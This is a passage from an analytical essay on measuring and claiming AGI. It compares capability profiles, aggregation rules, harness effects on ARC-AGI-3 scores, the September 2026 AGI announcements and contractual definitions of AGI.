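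Those scientific and logical questions may explain why the models' ranking agreed with standard benchmarks, whereas GPT-4o only tied with ELIZA in the test with human judges. In a further experiment, the researchers banned questions about identity and surface style, and the relationships between models stayed mostly stable. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the contestants and what they imitated also differed from those in the test with human judges.

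The game also doesn't guarantee a single ranking. Agent A might pass against B, and B against C, while A fails against C. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that this can't happen beyond a limited margin of error if the agents meet certain conditions, including that B, when judging, sometimes starts a game about C. For agents that don't meet these conditions, the researchers calculate scores like chess ratings, which give each player one number even if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

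### What a more informative test would need

A pass would count as evidence of general intelligence only if the judges looked for general intelligence. They could work from a list of capacities, practise with feedback and earn money for correct verdicts. Jones and Bergen suggest testing the effects of practice, incentives, expert judges and games that last for hours. A long game should include a break and a return to earlier topics, to test memory.

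Researchers would also have to show that the judges can detect a missing capacity. ELIZA is too weak a control, because judges who spot it might still miss a fluent machine that plans poorly. A better control would be a modern model with one known handicap, such as losing everything said more than ten messages ago. If judges pass the handicapped version as often as the intact one, a pass isn't evidence of memory.

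Judges can identify a machine because it answers too well, so they should decide separately which witness is human and which gave the better answers. People and machines should get the same coaching and any persona should be given to both. A system that matches people on the quality of its answers to new questions has shown something closer to what Turing had in mind than one that only seems human, at least for capacities that can be tested through typed text.

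This would take far more games than anyone has run. Estimating a win rate to within five percentage points takes about 385 games, so testing one system on ten capacities separately would take 3,850. That is nearly four times as many as Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments used for all six systems.

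## What testing AI systems capacity by capacity shows

Testing ten capacities one by one takes much less work with set tasks than with thousands of Turing games. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published scores from such tasks for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. Their test has ten CHC-based components, each worth 10 points.

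### Two profiles from 2025

| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

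GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. A system with five or six points in every component could have the same total, but it would be worse at mathematics and better at remembering, for example, a meeting from the previous week.

The totals are also a poor guide to progress. GPT-5 scored 57 points to GPT-4's 27, but none of the gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Those three components account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacks, so another two years of the same work may close less of the gap than a reader would expect from the totals alone.

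Many of the points depend on a pass mark. A model gets two points for deduction if it correctly answers 86 per cent of the questions in a set of logic puzzles. It gets one point for adaptation if it makes fewer than 15 errors in a card-sorting game where the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 got no points for adaptation because it missed the pass mark, but it may still have some ability to adapt.

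Full marks on the pattern puzzles require a score in the top tenth of the human population. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100 describes somebody who has mastered everything on the list, not an ordinary graduate. A score of 57 therefore does not mean 57 per cent of a typical adult's intelligence. What a typical adult would score is unknown, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not give the whole battery to a sample of people.

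GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on a demanding set of tests, with no points for remembering associations, stories or exact wording. An examiner might introduce the model to several fictional people, wait until it has had 48 hours' worth of other experience, and then ask which of them was the botanist. In other tests, the examiner teaches it a named cipher, or tells it always to use the Oxford comma and checks a week later whether it still does so unprompted. The examiner must ask the questions in a new session, with external tools such as internet search turned off.

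In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two scores. The zeros are therefore for products from 2023 and 2025, and a current model might do better. It is harder to say how much better for memory, because that depends partly on what counts as an external tool.

### One verdict from ten scores

An aggregation rule turns a profile into one verdict. The total in the table is an average, so a high score in one component can make up for a low score in another. GPT-5's percentage scores of 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 average 57. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores' product, so a single zero makes it zero. The minimum is also zero. GPT-4 gets zero under both of these rules too, so neither shows any of the progress between the two models.

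Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, considers what would happen if GPT-5's score for memory storage rose to 30 per cent and nothing else changed:

| Rule | GPT-5 | With 30 per cent for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 54 |
| Minimum | 0 | 30 |

The same improvement looks trivial under one rule and enormous under another. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, so strengths should not fully compensate for weaknesses. To avoid choosing a single degree of strictness, he uses a family of averages:

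M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how far strengths can compensate. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and as p becomes more and more negative it approaches the minimum. At p = 0.5, for example, the square roots of GPT-5's scores average 7.0, and squaring that gives 49. Fourati's final measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24 and GPT-4 gets 7. (He starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of 57, which makes little difference.)

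Zeros would make M(p) zero for half of that range, so Fourati replaces them with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16, but it would be 8 if that number were a thousand times smaller. His final measure is much less sensitive to this choice, since keeping the zero would still give GPT-5 about 22.

He also points out that GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's visual puzzles, are closer to 24 than to 57. This is weak support, because ARC-AGI-2 tests one kind of reasoning, and a program can become very good at it without gaining any long-term memory or hearing. The winning entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

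Another problem with strict rules is that the result depends on how finely the capacities are divided. GPT-5 scores 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning if the parts of that capacity are averaged in the usual way. Fourati gets 19 per cent with a weighted geometric mean, because GPT-5 scores zero for card sorting. If the list of narrow abilities were long enough, a rule based on the lowest score would deny general intelligence to a tone-deaf professor. A strict rule is therefore reasonable only for broad capacities, and only if most adults reach the required level.

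The average has the opposite fault. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory, yet be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. Under Fourati's rule, a system with nine perfect scores and one zero would get about 36. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits Fourati's approach better than their own average. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total, which is good advice under any rule.

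### Workarounds for missing memory

Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when people use one of a system's strengths to cover for a weakness. Their main example is the context window, the text a model can take in at once, which counts as working memory in their scheme. A programmer can paste all of a company's code into the window at the start of each session. The model then answers as if it remembered the code, but it keeps nothing when the session ends.

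They argue that this takes a lot of computing power and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. A rough calculation supports the second point. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads 120,000 words daily. A window of a million tokens (pieces of words) holds about 750,000 English words, so this reading alone would fill it in six or seven days, without counting anything the person saw or heard.

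Internet search is their other example. A model that often misremembers facts can look them up instead. Search masks both its unreliable recall and its lack of any record of its own past experience.

One can argue that a workaround that succeeds should count as a capacity, since people also use aids such as shopping lists. The framework that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in March 2026 gives this argument some support, because it scores what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. Burnell and colleagues regard "short-term" and "long-term" memory as mechanisms of the human brain that a machine need not share, so they would test only how well the machine keeps track of information over time. They would also test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use.

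They acknowledge that if a system may search the internet for a historical event, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. They compare treating the search as memory to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison group get the same tools.

The two approaches could give the same product different scores. Suppose a chatbot saves notes about each user and reloads them in the next session. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude external tools, but it isn't clear whether built-in notes count as external. The chatbot might get zero for memory storage if they do, and several points if they don't.

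The reply is right about workarounds that pass the same tests. If a system still uses the Oxford comma after a week because it wrote itself a note, it has remembered the instruction in every way that matters to the user. But the tests must be long and varied enough to show where the workaround fails. Notes work well for names and rules but much less well for recognising a voice, and Hendrycks and colleagues test both.

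### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose draw on psychology and neuroscience more widely than on CHC theory alone. The match with the CHC-based list is loose:

| Google DeepMind's faculty | Nearest components in the CHC-based list |
|---|---|
| Perception | Visual and auditory processing, part of reading |
| Generation (speech, text, actions) | Writing, parts of visual and auditory processing |
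| Attention | No component of its own |
| Learning | Long-term memory storage |
| Memory | General knowledge, working memory, storage and retrieval |
| Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | No component of its own |
| Executive functions | Planning and adaptation, within on-the-spot reasoning |
| Problem solving | Mathematics, in part |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind, within on-the-spot reasoning |

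Google DeepMind's list leaves out speed, which Burnell and colleagues want to measure separately because it depends on hardware and networks as well as thinking. The biggest practical difference between the two lists is how much weight they give each capacity. The CHC-based list from Hendrycks and colleagues gives mathematics 10 points out of 100, and planning and adaptation together only 2. Burnell and colleagues treat mathematics as one kind of problem solving and make executive functions a whole faculty. A model that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at planning would therefore look better on the CHC-based list.

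The Google DeepMind protocol is stricter about evidence. Examiners should keep the tasks private so that they cannot appear in any model's training data, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in format, and each system's percentile within the human sample should come with an estimate of its uncertainty. A score below the human median on any faculty counts as a significant weakness.

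Reaching the median on all ten faculties is harder than it sounds. If the faculties all correlated at 0.5, as in the earlier example with ten tests, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all of them. If they didn't correlate at all, only about one in a thousand would be. A machine that fell just short on one faculty could therefore have a more even profile than most people.

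So far the framework is mainly a plan. The profiles in the paper belong to three imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that several faculties lack good tests. To get more tests, they announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, covering learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by one of the winners, zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games that won the prize for executive functions. In one group of games, the player can gather resources or spend several turns building a farm, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, a small model, called starting a farm "a critical mistake" but kept building because it had to finish what it had started. In another group, the player must discover which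 creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B found a winning match-up on its third turn but kept rechecking worse ones until the rules changed.

The five people who tried the creature games found them easy. The models' failures are revealing because both had the information they needed and didn't act on it. But five testers are not a representative sample, so the results can't give a percentile. zxsimon also doubts that success in such games predicts success in ordinary work, and a low score could result from a badly worded prompt instead of a missing ability.

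### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in Chollet's series, uses games to test one group of capacities. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out (*Schema*, 2026). Later levels recombine the same rules into harder puzzles. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for a competition.

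The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it takes. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. The penalty for exceeding the baseline is quadratic, so an agent that takes 80 actions when the median is 40 earns about a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game when the benchmark came out in March 2026, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure for people, but an average below 100 per cent is plausible, because the standard for each level is based only on people who finished it.

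By September the scores were very different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's new model on the semi-private games with two harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model the task and carries out its actions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

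| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the first row, where Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than it did with the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8 per cent and Astra's 62.7 per cent with that same harness, which is still a very large gain.

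An experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the harness matters so much. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had searched earlier models' recorded games for reasoning errors. OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that much of the confusion came from the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote only a sixth as much.

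Much of the difference between Astra's two scores therefore probably comes from memory rather than the ability to work out a game's rules, so a test of that ability was also a test of memory. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness, arguing that it treats all companies alike and that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. But human players kept their thoughts from one move to the next, so in that respect the adapter comes closer to the conditions people had.

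The adapter is also a general tool, since OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' warnings that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation, but ARC Prize's description of the adapter mentions only retained reasoning and compaction. Tycho, by contrast, is a harness designed for these games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, it had already reached 100 per cent on the public games in July, partly by having a builder write a program that simulates each game. Anyone can practise on the public games, so that score is weaker evidence about performance on new ones.

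With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines learned to finish the games, and that prediction has failed, at least for these games. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

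### Wordless puzzles in text form

In March, the best system barely scored on ARC-AGI-3, which requires no vocabulary or knowledge of the world. This was good evidence that systems trained on text fail when a problem comes without words. Six months later, results on the same benchmark are good evidence against that claim, even if we count only the 62.7 per cent score.

Astra's result still provides little evidence about its visual processing, because the harness sends it each frame as text, with thousands of symbols standing for the cells of the grid, rather than as the picture a person would see. A model may do well with text and worse with pictures, as GPT-5 did in Haznitrama and colleagues' token search.

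Astra also kept notes in a compact shorthand of its own, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which changes to make in which order. One note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which described changes to two coloured mechanisms. These notes are closer to algebra than to conversation, but they are still writing. Astra has therefore shown that it can solve problems nobody has described in words, but not that it can solve them without anything like language. The patients with aphasia whom Kean and colleagues tested, by contrast, could find rules with almost no working grammar.

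OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only what appeared on the screen. Players have published detailed guides to the game, so it tests perception better than it tests the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Showing a model the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games as images would test both abilities together.

The choice of categories also affects how much the breakthrough counts. Hendrycks and colleagues link ARC-AGI-3 to adaptation, the card-sorting ability worth one point out of 100. If Astra had matched GPT-5 in everything else, its gain from almost nothing to almost full marks might have raised the total from 57 to 58. On Google DeepMind's list, the same gain could have improved the scores for learning, executive functions and problem solving.

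### Whether human categories fit machines

Both lists take their categories from people, and these may not suit machines. CHC theory groups abilities because they correlate across people. The same groups need not hold in a language model, and GPT-5's detailed scores suggest that some don't. Within auditory processing, GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm or musical judgement. Within working memory, it got full marks for text, none for sound and one point out of four for images. Dividing its abilities by type of input might describe it better than dividing them by type of thinking. These scores come from one model, but Ilić and Gignac also found that the CHC pattern did not fit the scores of 591 models.

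Machines also have abilities that people lack. Language models receive text without seeing or hearing it, which Burnell and colleagues treat as a separate form of perception. They call it an easier version of reading, because the model doesn't have to pick out letters from an image, and they suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. Some systems can also sense distance with lasers or produce images directly, and neither list was designed around such abilities.

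Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a test of on-the-spot reasoning predicts much about a person but may not predict much about an AI, so they give all ten components equal weight. But equal weighting is still a choice, and it gives a system as much credit for speed as for reasoning. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

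These doubts matter less if the aim is to find out whether a machine can do what people can do. A list of human capacities is right for that purpose because it describes the target without assuming that the machine works like a brain. The list is much less reliable for explaining why a machine fails or predicting what else it will fail at. A person's poor score on a memory test may indicate trouble with other kinds of remembering, while a machine's could be due to a wrong setting in the harness.

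Researchers could instead derive categories of machine ability from correlations between task scores, as psychologists did for people. They would test models on hundreds of narrow tasks in text, images, sound and actions, using several harnesses for each model. Some of the resulting groups might match human categories, while others might have no human name.

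## What a claim of general intelligence has to state

### The September 2026 claims

The best-known announcements that AGI had arrived included no list of capacities. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made one of them when the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) relays a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Live Science reported that he predicted at the same event that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to Astra itself. In an interview, he said more directly, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

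Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on social media three days after the launch. According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*, he wrote "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years" and then "AGI has arrived." (The model o1 was an earlier OpenAI system.)

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a co-author of the reply to the Nature commentary, complained within hours that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions".

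Huang had made a similar announcement in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*), citing the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). Without a definition, nobody can tell whether his claim about Astra confirms the March claim or replaces it. Huang also has a commercial interest, since Astra was reportedly trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). That interest is a good reason to check his claim, but it doesn't make it false.

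Others have been more cautious. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a blog post about a later model from Anthropic, defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts on most intellectual tasks people can do at a computer. The post explicitly leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people and most jobs, and concludes that the model is "almost" AGI.

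Readers may dislike that definition, but they can see what would change the verdict. The testing was less exact than the definition. Among other things, the blogger asked the model to turn a tiny keyboard into a game console and to launch a business. Both results sound impressive, but to compare the model with "most human experts", some experts would have to attempt the same tasks.

### What a checkable claim contains

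People who disagree about a claim of AGI should be able to agree on what evidence would settle it. The claim therefore has to specify which capacities it covers, what level it requires and compared with whom, how the results combine into one verdict, which system it describes, how the tests work and who checks them. If any of these is left open, two people can interpret the claim differently and reach opposite answers.

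The capacities that a claim of AGI includes can determine whether a model qualifies before any testing starts. In April, Hassabis named continual learning as a problem researchers still had to solve. People carry what they learn into later situations, whereas models don't automatically update what they know. A model that doesn't change after release will probably fail if the claim includes continual learning, but may pass if the claim leaves it out.

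A claim of general intelligence also has to state which tasks it excludes. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work" and doesn't exclude physical jobs. A system that did all desk work better than people and no physical work would meet this definition in an economy where desk work accounts for 60 per cent of wages, but not in one where it accounts for 40 per cent.

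A claim of general intelligence has to state the required level of ability separately from the range of abilities. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks generality is enough and that AGI had therefore already arrived by 2023. He argues that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, expects a truly intelligent system to learn and reason better than people while reading far less than they do. The two could therefore disagree about whether Astra is AGI even if they agreed about everything it can do.

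"Human level" also depends on which humans the system is compared with. Suppose a system outperforms 80 per cent of all adults on legal questions, which puts it about 0.84 standard deviations above their average. If lawyers average 1.5 standard deviations above all adults, and their scores have the same spread, the system is 0.66 standard deviations below the average lawyer and outperforms only about 25 per cent of lawyers.

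A claim of general intelligence also has to state how it combines the results. GPT-5's ten CHC-based scores had an average of 57 and a minimum of zero, so the verdict can depend on which figure is used. The phrase "better than most people at most tasks" can hide a similar choice. Suppose five people each do five tasks. On three of the tasks, the system beats Ann, Ben and a different third person each time. On the other two, it loses to everybody. The system beats most people on three of the five tasks, so it passes if the count is by task. But it beats only Ann and Ben on most tasks, so it fails if the count is by person.

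The name "Astra" doesn't identify one system. OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and thezvi, in *AI #197*, describes its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness. A claim should name the version, since what holds for one may fail for the next. It should also describe the harness, since Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one and as much as 99.9 per cent with another.

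A company also cannot credit one model with what several of its models have done. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. If the proof is correct, it is strong evidence about what OpenAI's models can do together, but for Astra alone it is mainly evidence of skill at checking proofs.

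Test conditions include the number of attempts. Burnell and colleagues note that a system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task. A system that solves each problem in 40 per cent of independent attempts has a 99.4 per cent chance (1 − 0.6¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten. If the pass mark is 90 per cent, that system fails on single attempts but passes on the best of ten. The best-of-ten score is little use to someone who can't tell which answer is right. People in the comparison group should get as many attempts as the machine.

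Outside verification guards against selective reporting only if it covers the choice of tests as well as the marking. Suppose a company runs twenty tests on a system, which scores 70 per cent on ten of them and 30 per cent on the rest, and publishes only the ten higher scores. If the pass mark is 60 per cent, the system passes on the published average of 70 but fails on the true average of 50. An auditor who rechecked only the published scores would find nothing wrong.

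### Brockman's claim in checkable form

One way to make Brockman's "we're there" checkable is to use the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues proposed, because their framework already includes a level and a reference group. The claim might then read as follows.

The version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, run with the Provider Adapter harness, scores at or above the human median on each of the ten faculties. The median comes from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Bodily movement doesn't count. Neither the system nor the adults may search the internet. Examiners independent of OpenAI choose private tasks, allow one attempt at each and publish every result.

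| Item | In the rewritten claim | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Capacities | Ten faculties, without bodily movement | Strong results in mathematics and in discovering the rules of games, but no direct tests of several other proposed abilities |
| Level and reference group | Median of a representative adult sample | ARC-AGI-3 compares Astra with people who finished each level |
| Aggregation rule | At or above the median on all ten | Unusable until all ten faculties have scores |
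| System | September version with the adapter | ARC-AGI-3 results with and without the adapter |
| Test conditions | Private tasks, one attempt, same tools for people | Semi-private games for ARC-AGI-3 |
| Verifier | Independent examiners who publish everything | ARC Prize for ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's own reports for many other benchmarks |

This evidence neither confirms nor refutes the claim. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so it would probably pass the mathematical part of problem solving. That score doesn't show how well it would do on attention or social cognition. Even for conversation, the AGI Society's comparison table cites results from earlier GPT models. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, but that doesn't show whether Astra has the same weakness.

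Brockman could reasonably prefer his own company's definition, in which case the relevant evidence would come from tests of work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam. These scores can show whether Astra outperforms people only if we know how employees do on the same tasks and the tasks represent most paid work. Aguilera Briones (2026) adds in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the charter compares machines with human workers but doesn't specify the occupations, the quality required, the supervision allowed, the cost or the time.

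So the two versions need almost entirely different evidence. A company could collect both kinds, but it would have to say beforehand which kind its claim depends on.

### Existing schemes

Three schemes cover some of these items. Levels of AGI, the 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates depth of performance separately from breadth. Its levels run from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", and each can apply to a narrow system or a general one. A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. The scheme grades autonomy separately, so a system can reach a high level without acting on its own initiative.

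With this vocabulary, Agüera y Arcas could say that emerging AGI arrived by 2023, Hassabis could say that competent AGI hasn't arrived, and both could be right. But the scheme can't yet settle whether Astra is competent. Morris and colleagues describe what a suitable set of benchmarks would need but don't supply one, and they let whoever applies the scheme decide some details of how human percentiles translate into levels.

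Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, instead listed ten concrete tasks for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They treated success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

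Forrester, a research and consulting firm, objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. The scoring supports the first complaint, because a system that succeeded at everything except the books, the screenplays and the discoveries would complete seven of the ten tasks, one short of the threshold. To pass, it would need at least one achievement that very few people ever manage. Almost every human would fail, so the list is more useful for confirming general intelligence than for ruling it out.

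The charge of moving the goalposts is weaker, because Marcus and Brundage fixed their tasks and their threshold long before Astra existed. But Marcus also helped develop the CHC-based definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires long-term memory but no prize-winning work. A system could meet either standard and fail the other, so Marcus too has to state which one he is applying.

Aguilera Briones compares definitions instead of adding another. His framework rates each one as low, partial or high on five criteria:

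- whether competent people would agree on the outcome of a test
- whether it requires breadth
- whether it states the role of autonomy
- whether it specifies the standard of comparison
- whether its threshold keeps the same meaning over time

He also records who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, what outside checks exist and who may change the rule. He doesn't combine any of this into a total.

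He then applies the framework to a claim he composed from common arguments, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | Example | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Composite of popular usage | Can pass |
| Replacement of paid work | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
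| Position on a scale | Levels of AGI | Emerging, not arrived |
| Match with the human ability profile | CHC-based definition | Fails |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Chollet's definition | Fails |

A sixth position, that AGI has no single definition and needs none, gives no verdict at all.

The arrival claim can pass only under the performance-based definition, which also has the lowest ratings. That definition gets "partial" for testability and "low" on everything else, because the claimant may choose the tasks after seeing what the system does well. The claim sounds stricter because it compares the system with a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison but require a match across the whole range of abilities, while the arrival claim requires one only on "many" tasks.

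A defender can answer that the stricter definitions require the wrong things. If a system can do most of an educated adult's paid work, its inability to remember last week may not seem to matter. Aguilera Briones accepts that this argument has force, but regards it as an argument for choosing one definition over another, and thinks its proponents should say so openly.

The comparison is limited because one author selected the definitions, composed the claim and did all the scoring. He checked that the result held under a different grouping of the definitions, but he devised that grouping too. He says that others still need to apply the framework independently, so the ratings are best read as a worked example.

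The evidence is also from 2024 and 2025. The verdict of failure under Chollet's definition depends on the best entry in the 2025 competition, which solved 24 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The 2026 winner far exceeded that score. A high score on one benchmark doesn't by itself establish efficient learning, but the verdict needs revisiting. A well-specified definition should allow the verdict to change when the evidence does.

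### Contracts, regulators and journals

Parties to a contract can insist on a definition, and for several years a great deal of money depended on the meaning of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes a clause under which Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI already referred to licensing its "pre-AGI technologies". The phrase about economically valuable work in OpenAI's charter was too loose to determine whether AGI existed. A 2023 agreement reportedly used profit instead, so that AGI would exist when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

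A profit test is easier to check than most definitions of AGI, but it doesn't measure intelligence. A narrow product with few competitors could earn $100 billion, while a generally intelligent system might earn much less if several companies sold something equally good.

OpenAI's board had the sole authority to declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. This was a weakness because OpenAI stood to gain from the declaration. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a new agreement that required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not name the panel's members or the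 standard they would apply.

The panel provision lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) published the present terms on 27 April. The revenue payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The published summary mentions neither AGI nor a panel. Willison infers that the AGI clause is gone, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

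The two companies with the most direct reason to define AGI thus chose to replace the term with dates and a cap. When reporters asked in September 2026 whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the October 2025 terms, the expert panel would have reviewed a formal declaration, and its verdict could have ended the revenue payments. Under the new terms, he could welcome everyone to the AGI era without risking those payments.

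Regulators could also require a definition before attaching legal duties to the term. Aguilera Briones argues that public institutions need to be able to contest, certify and revise such definitions, because adopting a company's own threshold is like letting a company write the safety standard it must meet. He warns that handing the task to an unaccountable ministry or a favoured national company would only change who controls the verdict. He doesn't claim that any regulator already works this way.

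A law or contract can sometimes use a quantity that is far easier to check than intelligence, such as computing power. The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property before any declaration of AGI, its models were subject to computing-power thresholds. However, two models trained with the same amount of computing power can differ greatly in what they can do.

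Journals and standards bodies could make the six items a condition of publishing or certifying a claim about AGI. An editor would only have to send back a paper that omitted the reference group or the harness, without deciding which definition is correct. Readers could then see whether two papers with opposite conclusions differed over the evidence or in what they tested for.

### Objections to defining AGI

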